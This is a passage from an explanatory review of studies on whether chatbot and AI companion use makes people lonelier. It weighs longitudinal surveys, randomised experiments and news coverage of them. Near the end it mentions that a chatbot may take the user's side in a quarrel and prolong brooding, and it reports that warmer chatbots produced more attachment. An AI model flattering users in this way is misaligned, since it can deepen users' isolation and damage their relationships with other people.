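Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving home, a breakup, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but didn't go on to use chatbots more. None of the other events predicted a change in social connection or chatbot use, so these events are unlikely to be a common cause of both.

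But the events Hedrih lists don't include falling out with a close friend, losing a job or becoming ill. The timing could also hide an effect. Someone who talked to a chatbot every night for three weeks after a breakup, then stopped, would show no increase four months later.

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. Exploratory analyses can involve several measures and models, which makes at least one chance result more likely. The finding that chatbot use predicts isolation needs repeating in new data, especially since it appeared on only one of the two measures.

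### Headlines that claim too much

This study doesn't support The Star's headline about it, which claimed that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". Folk and Dunn observed what people chose to do and didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so they can't show that chatbot use caused the loneliness. The average effect was also small, so many users could still have become less lonely.

The article also says that people who increased their use tended to feel "more isolated and less socially connected". The claim about social connection is wrong, because chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in it. Further down, the article reports the researchers' warning that their results are not definitive, but many readers will see only the headline.

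More careful accounts also overstate the findings at times. The Association for Psychological Science article says at one point that increased chatbot use "led to" more emotional isolation. In the same article, Dunn says only that it can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. Hedrih's headline, which says turning to chatbots "may exacerbate" loneliness, is closer to what the researchers wrote.

### Other studies disagree about harm

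*Living with AI Companions* is sometimes a better guide to heavy users, because everyone surveyed already used Character.ai at the start. It reports a survey of 1,182 American adults, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Only one of the six items in its measure of wellbeing is about loneliness.

How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later (the coefficient was −0.03, well within the range of chance). But people who used chatbots more at the start also tended to use them more a year later, and those who used them more at that point had lower wellbeing. This indirect link was also about −0.03, but it was statistically significant.

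The indirect link is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers measured later chatbot use and later wellbeing in the same survey. People who became unhappy for some other reason and then turned to chatbots would produce the same result. The evidence that chatbots displace time with other people has the same problem. More intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether that time fell after chatbot use rose. They also didn't test whether unhappy people go on to use chatbots more, because their equations for later chatbot use leave out earlier wellbeing.

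The Japanese study *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier and had lower wellbeing. Over the six months, the researchers did not find that these uses were linked to wellbeing through loneliness. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived. It is also possible that there was never any effect and lonelier people were just more likely to ask ChatGPT for advice.

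The study with participants closest in age to Gallup's respondents linked feeling supported by chatbots to both lower and higher loneliness. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200 of them across all three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness. But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social situations, and the more anxious students later became lonelier.

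A girl who talks through her worries with a chatbot might feel less alone that month but find her classmates harder to talk to by the end of term. Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with other people, though, so the study doesn't show that chatbots replaced friends.

The link between chatbot support and lower loneliness was stronger among students who already had good support from family and friends, and it wasn't significant among those with little support. If chatbots do help, they may help least the students who most need it. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which students were in which class. Because classmates tend to resemble one another, the sample contains less independent information than 1,200 unrelated students would, and some results may look more certain than they are. Hu also measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used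 them, so a student who talked to one every night and found it useless would get a low score.

In their September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues write that longitudinal evidence on adolescents' mood and anxiety "remains especially limited", and they describe only one such study. In that study, *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in spring and autumn 2022. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

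This supports the idea that distressed teenagers turn to AI, and Huang and colleagues found that wanting to escape problems and wanting social contact partly explained the link. But they didn't test loneliness as an outcome, and they collected their data before chatbots like ChatGPT became part of teenagers' daily lives. A voice assistant that sets alarms and plays songs is much less likely than a chatbot to replace a friend.

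Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined interviews with two years of Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika. Signs of distress in the users' language increased while they were using the app. But people who post about a companion app may be unusually attached to it or unusually troubled, and distress in a post isn't the same as loneliness.

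*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found "positive bi-directional effects" between chatbot use and loneliness. The review's one-sentence summary doesn't include how many of the papers followed people over time, so it is unclear how strongly the finding supports a loop in which each increases the other.

These studies more consistently support the idea that lonely or distressed people turn to AI than the idea that AI makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn found evidence for the first idea on both of their measures, and Huang and colleagues found something similar for anxiety and depression. The evidence of harm is small, indirect or limited to one measure, and Hu's study includes evidence of relief.

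### What following people over time can't rule out

Comparing people with their own averages controls only for things about them that don't change. When a friendship is ending, for example, a person's AI use may rise before their loneliness does, even if the chatbot causes none of the loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that the results shouldn't be called a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

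The time between surveys also affects whether a study can detect an effect. Suppose a month of heavy chatbot use makes someone 0.4 points lonelier, and that effect halves each month. Four months later, only 0.025 points remain, which a survey would almost certainly not detect. Folk and Dunn's questions cover the whole four months, so a single survey might record both the use and the loneliness, but it would not show which came first. Gaps can also be too short. If chatbots do harm by slowly weakening friendships, the loneliness might take two or three years to appear, far longer than Hu's 16 weeks.

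Dropout can also bias the results. Of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants, 979 (46%) completed all four surveys. The study would understate any harm if the people who became loneliest were the most likely to stop answering, and overstate it if people who became less lonely were too busy to reply.

In the Character.ai study, 63% of participants didn't return for the follow-up. Most of them had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited and paid them. Of the roughly 480 who were still active there, more than 90% answered again, which suggests that most people were willing to continue. But those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning, based partly on how many paid tasks they had completed on Prolific. This correction can't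 show what happened to the missing heavy users if their lives changed in ways that couldn't be predicted from the first survey.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing circumstances because researchers choose at random who stops. In one such trial, Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

### From adults in four countries to young people in 16

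Folk and Dunn's study covered only four countries, all of them among the 16 in the Gallup survey. Its participants were also much older than Gallup's. Their average age was 40, so few can have been under 23, and none were under 18.

Age could change the results in either direction. A 16-year-old who talks to a chatbot at night still sees classmates every weekday, which may protect him from losing touch with people, while a 40-year-old who works from home has no such routine. But teenagers are still forming friendships and learning how to handle an argument, so time away from other people might harm them more. Folk and Dunn's study makes it more plausible that lonely young people turn to AI and that AI may make some of them lonelier, but it can't be used to estimate either effect for Gallup's respondents.

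The association between chatbot use and loneliness varies between countries. *Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of adults in six European countries in autumn 2023. Users of social chatbots were significantly lonelier than non-users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, but not in Finland or Ireland. The first four countries are also in the Gallup survey. The Irish result may only reflect small numbers, since roughly 50 of the 588 respondents there (about 9%) used these chatbots.

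Among older people in Guangzhou, in southern China, the association ran the other way. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with fewer human connections. Hu found nearly the opposite among Chinese students, for whom chatbot support was linked to lower loneliness mainly when they already had good support from other people. The Guangzhou researchers questioned people only once, so their result doesn't show that AI helped. But the contrast is a good reason not to assume that findings for one age group apply to another, even within the same country.

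## What happens to loneliness when AI use is changed by experiment

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who uses AI, so AI use no longer depends on how lonely people already are. If 600 of 2,000 young people are lonely and everyone chooses freely, the lonely ones may be much more likely to take up a chatbot. If researchers instead split the 2,000 into two equal groups at random, each group will contain about 300 lonely people (between 280 and 320 in 95% of such splits). The split also evens out shyness, family income, friendships that are about to end and anything else the researchers never thought to ask about. If one group later turns out much lonelier than the other, something that happened after the split must be the reason.

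Something other than the AI may cause a difference in loneliness between the groups. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and some may give the answers they think the researchers want. More people may drop out of one group than the other, which undoes some of the balance created by random assignment. Researchers also have to count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who broke the rules, because people who can stay away from ChatGPT for two weeks probably differ from people who can't.

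### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. The one-day break made the two conditions look more alike, which the researchers hoped would discourage people from guessing the expected answer or quitting. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. The researchers had to rely on participants to report using other assistants on their phones.

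Participants answered questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and four more times during the study. The main result is a coefficient, β:

β = (change in the 14-day group − change in the one-day group) / standard deviation of loneliness at the start

For example, if loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average falls by 2 points in the 14-day group and by 1 point in the one-day group, β is −0.1. The estimated β was −0.10 (p = 0.03), which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01. If 30% of people were lonely initially, a shift of that size would leave about 27% lonely.

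Two weeks after the study ended, when participants were free to use AI again, the difference was −0.16, with an interval of about −0.30 to −0.03. The two intervals overlap so much that the effect may not have grown. The effect may have lasted because people in the 14-day group didn't fully go back to their old habits. They reported using AI less than the one-day group did, although the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

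Dropout is a concern because 86% of the 14-day group completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the one-day group had matched the 14-day group's rate, about 37 more of its members would have answered. Those 37 would have to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the others in their group to cancel out the effect, which seems unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the results to allow for dropout and got similar estimates.

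The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. If participants had been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, they would probably have reported better moods too. A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3. When the true effect is much smaller than a study can reliably detect, estimates that reach significance are often inflated by chance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the payments to participants, but it had no role in the research, and the result is not favorable to its product.

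The experiment provides little evidence about companionship. Productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations they shared. Recruitment also probably excluded the people most attached to a chatbot, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who talks to the same character every night might want much more.

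### A month of personal conversations

A French experiment comes much closer to companionship. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. Those who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and had more depressive feelings. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365, which makes this by far the largest of the experiments.

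The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish the experiment and calculated an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A statistically significant effect could therefore still be small, since one of that size would raise the share of lonely people from 30% to only about 32%.

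The plan includes two measures of loneliness, the three-item UCLA scale and a self-rating from 0 to 10. Using both guards against misleadingly low UCLA scores from people who count the chatbot as company.

Fréget and colleagues had argued in advance that talking things through might help people make sense of their worries, or might keep them dwelling on problems they would otherwise have put aside. The results fit the second idea better. Participants still found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov, so enjoyment is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is helping.

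But the experiment changed two things at once. The first group used AI more and also spent time every day on their own feelings, goals and concerns. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have shown how much of the harm came from the AI.

### A chatbot, another student or a diary

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted a chatbot, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, to behave like an ideal friend, and PsyPost reports that it listened actively and expressed care without judging. Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

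UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media, and by 2% among those who texted the chatbot, according to Antipov. Texting the chatbot did no better than writing in a journal.

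These percentages describe average scores, so they don't mean that 9% of the students stopped being lonely. They also depend on how researchers score the answers. On a scale from 20 to 80, a student who goes from 45 to 41 has improved by 9%. On a scale from 0 to 60, the same answers would take the student from 25 to 21, an improvement of 16%. The comparison between the groups is more informative than either percentage.

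Metko writes in the newsletter BrainPost that students in the peer group met their partners in person. This gave the human partners an advantage unrelated to texting, since a meeting, or even the prospect of one, could matter more to a new university student than the messages. Unlike Sam, the partner could also become a friend to sit with in a lecture the following week.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, every day for three weeks or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, among 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

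Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a small effect. With about 100 students in each group, the estimate for Li and colleagues' chatbot would have a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, if earlier loneliness predicts later loneliness about as well as it usually does. The margin for Replika would be similar. Either experiment could easily miss an increase or decrease in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations.

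### Warmer and colder chatbots

Some experiments give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves, so they can't show whether a chatbot is better than none.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth in an experiment with 2,028 British adults. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, talk about feelings and show an interest in the user, and subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Participants talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to talk about either their emotional life or British politics.

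Warmth made no clear difference to loneliness. Kirk and colleagues combined an eight-item UCLA scale with questions about social connections into a score for "social health". This score was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any benefit of warmth was probably no more than a tenth of a standard deviation, and any harm was probably smaller.

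Warmth did affect how attached people became. People who used a warm chatbot were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were strongest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers estimated that the median chatbot released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

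The subject of conversation also had an effect. After a month, people who discussed their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about politics (−0.06 standard deviations). That score mostly covers mood, anxiety and depression, so the result isn't about loneliness. But it supports the suspicion that dwelling on personal problems every day caused part of the harm in the French experiment.

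In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had one of three kinds of conversation, which differed by subject. The researchers measured loneliness with eight questions on a scale from 1 to 4 and found no significant differences between conditions.

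In OpenAI's own report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues write that, among people who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT, those who used voice were less lonely than those who typed. Those assigned to personal conversations were lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because participants chose how long to talk. If an expressive voice keeps most people talking for 20 minutes, someone who stops after five may have friends to see, while someone who types for five minutes may be typical. Matching the two on time would then make voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect, because the researchers would no longer be comparing the groups formed by random assignment.

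Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports the trial's best-known result, that heavy use went with more loneliness and less socialising. This is also an association, like Gallup's, because the trial randomly assigned people a kind of chatbot but didn't control how many hours they spent with it.

### Relief within minutes

The most favorable results for AI companions come from asking people how they feel right after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports experiments in which adults recruited online felt significantly less lonely after talking to a companion for 15 minutes. Watching YouTube, playing video games and using social media did little to reduce loneliness, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

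Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, one that was helpful but showed no empathy reduced it a little, and one that was helpful, friendly and upbeat reduced it the most. These differences make it unlikely that people felt better just from having something to do for 15 minutes. Politeness could still explain part of the effect, since people who have just had a kind conversation may be reluctant to say it didn't help.

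In another of the experiments, people talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week and again reported relief. This is compatible with the result of the two-week experiment in Canada. A student's loneliness might be 50 out of 100 each evening, fall to 43 after a chat and return to 50 by the next evening. A researcher who asked before and after every chat would record relief every day, while one who asked only at the start and end of a fortnight would record none.

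The appeal of a warm chatbot also fades with use. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The mood boost from the warm versions shrank too, so a single 15-minute test measures a companion when it is most appealing.

*Штучний інтелект може зменшувати самотність* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, also reports relief, in five more recent studies of 1,447 people in Britain and the United States by researchers at Durham, Cardiff and Manchester. Talking to AI eased loneliness most among people who found the chatbot attentive and friendly. The article doesn't mention random assignment, and without it, people may have thought more highly of the chatbot because they felt better after the chat.

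### Time with other people

Two experiments that changed AI use in opposite directions both suggest that AI use reduces contact with people. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away, participants had more interactions in person (β = 0.18). In daily reports, they also said they interacted with more people (β = 0.15), and the gap between the groups widened during the study. When Fréget and colleagues added personal conversations with AI, participants ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov writes that they spent less time with friends and family. Either result could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both.

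The evidence on hours is a little weaker than the evidence on numbers of people. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that giving up AI significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference in daily reports over the two weeks was not significant (β = 0.13, p = 0.08), though it grew significantly from day to day. Participants spent about as long working as before, so the study does not support the idea that AI saves people time that they then spend with friends.

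Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group described turning to people for things they would have asked an AI, while 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives and 8.8% described changes for the worse or mixed changes. If the average effect is real, it may come from a minority whose lives changed noticeably.

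Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the extra contact explained the fall in loneliness. People who were spending more time with others after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, as did those who were more satisfied with their social lives. This part of the study is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI but not to spend more time with others. Someone who feels less lonely for another reason may start accepting invitations.

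It is less obvious how the French conversations could have led people to eat dinner alone. The researchers asked for one brief conversation a day, and ten minutes with a chatbot leaves most of the evening free. Louis Fréget told Fortune that a conversation might reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, making someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The analysis plan also raises the possibility that AI takes the user's side in a quarrel. Someone who is repeatedly told that the other person was wrong may put off making up with them.

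Antipov writes that specialists have found no convincing evidence that friendship with AI damages real relationships. The French results conflict with this, at least over a month. But the experiment with Replika found no effect on people's relationships, and *Living with AI Companions* reports only an association between heavier use and less time with others. The evidence that AI displaces human contact is better than it was a year ago, but most of it comes from two experiments in which people reported their own contact.

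### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What one group did | What the comparison group did | Length | Loneliness compared with that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants | Gave them up for one day | 14 days | Lower |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had daily personal conversations with AI | Carried on as usual | 28 days | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Texted a supportive chatbot | Wrote one sentence a day | 14 days | About the same |
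| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Played word games | 21 days | About the same |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a warm chatbot | Talked to a cold one | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Used voice or had set conversations with ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT in other ways | 28 days | No significant difference |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Talked to a companion | Watched videos or did other things | 15 minutes | Lower |

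The experiments disagree most sharply because they measured loneliness over different lengths of time. The one clear benefit appeared within minutes, and no experiment lasting two weeks or more found that adding a chatbot reduced loneliness.

The comparison group matters almost as much. Li and colleagues found that a chatbot was worse than another student at reducing loneliness and about as good as a diary, and a news story could truthfully report either comparison alone. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found a companion about as good as a person, but that person was an online stranger the participant had no reason to meet again. Unlike such a stranger, a fellow student becomes more valuable to the participant over two weeks.

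The kind of AI differs too. Fréget and colleagues let people choose any tool, and most probably chose a general assistant like ChatGPT. A companion app such as Replika might be more comforting, or harder to stop using. No experiment in the table compared companion apps with assistants over several weeks, so the results so far don't show whether either is safer over that period.

People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also respond differently from people whom researchers tell to do it. Someone with a busy social life may find a daily conversation a chore and lose time they would have spent with others. A boy who opens the app at midnight because he can't sleep and has nobody to call may get much more out of it. The French plan includes a separate comparison of people who were more and less lonely at the start, which would help to settle this. There is some reason to expect a difference,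 since the Stanford Social Innovation Review says that in the short experiments, relief came to people who had been lonelier beforehand.

### What the experiments mean for Gallup's finding

The experiments give the most support to the idea that AI companionship makes people lonelier, mainly because of the French experiment. It most closely matches what Gallup asked about, because ordinary people used whatever AI they liked for personal conversations. Zhao and colleagues add evidence that even practical use may be harmful, and comparing companionship users with everyone else would partly miss any such harm.

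The experiments support the idea that AI companionship relieves loneliness over an evening, but give it little support over a month. Brief relief would help explain why lonely people turn to chatbots. If a conversation makes someone feel better for an hour, they have a reason to return the next night, whatever happens to their loneliness over the year. None of these experiments directly tested whether loneliness leads people to AI.

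The experimental results are also not evidence against shared causes such as family trouble or shyness, which can still affect who uses AI and who is lonely outside an experiment. The French result shows that AI can add to loneliness, but it doesn't show that AI produced the association in Gallup's survey.

The participants also differ from Gallup's respondents in that they were adults or university students, which leaves out the 15- to 17-year-olds. Li and colleagues' first-semester students are the closest in age, and the chatbot did not measurably help or harm them. All the experiments whose location is clear took place in the United States, Canada, Britain or France, so they don't show how young people in Japan or Brazil might respond.

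Most users of AI companionship probably also use it less than the participants in the experiments did. Before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of the 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If Gallup's respondents are similar, a month of daily conversations is far more than most of them have tried, so the average effect on them should be smaller than in the experiments.

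If AI companionship raised loneliness by as much as giving up AI for two weeks lowered it, the odds ratio of loneliness between users and non-users would be only about 1.2. An effect of that size could explain all of a small gap in Gallup's data, but only part of a large one.

The harm could be greater if it builds up over years. Zhao and colleagues found that when people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had held an account for longer than among newer users. Their usual daily minutes of use made no difference. The researchers suggest that long use may have made AI a bigger part of people's routines. But people weren't randomly assigned to sign up early, and those who did may differ from later users in other ways.
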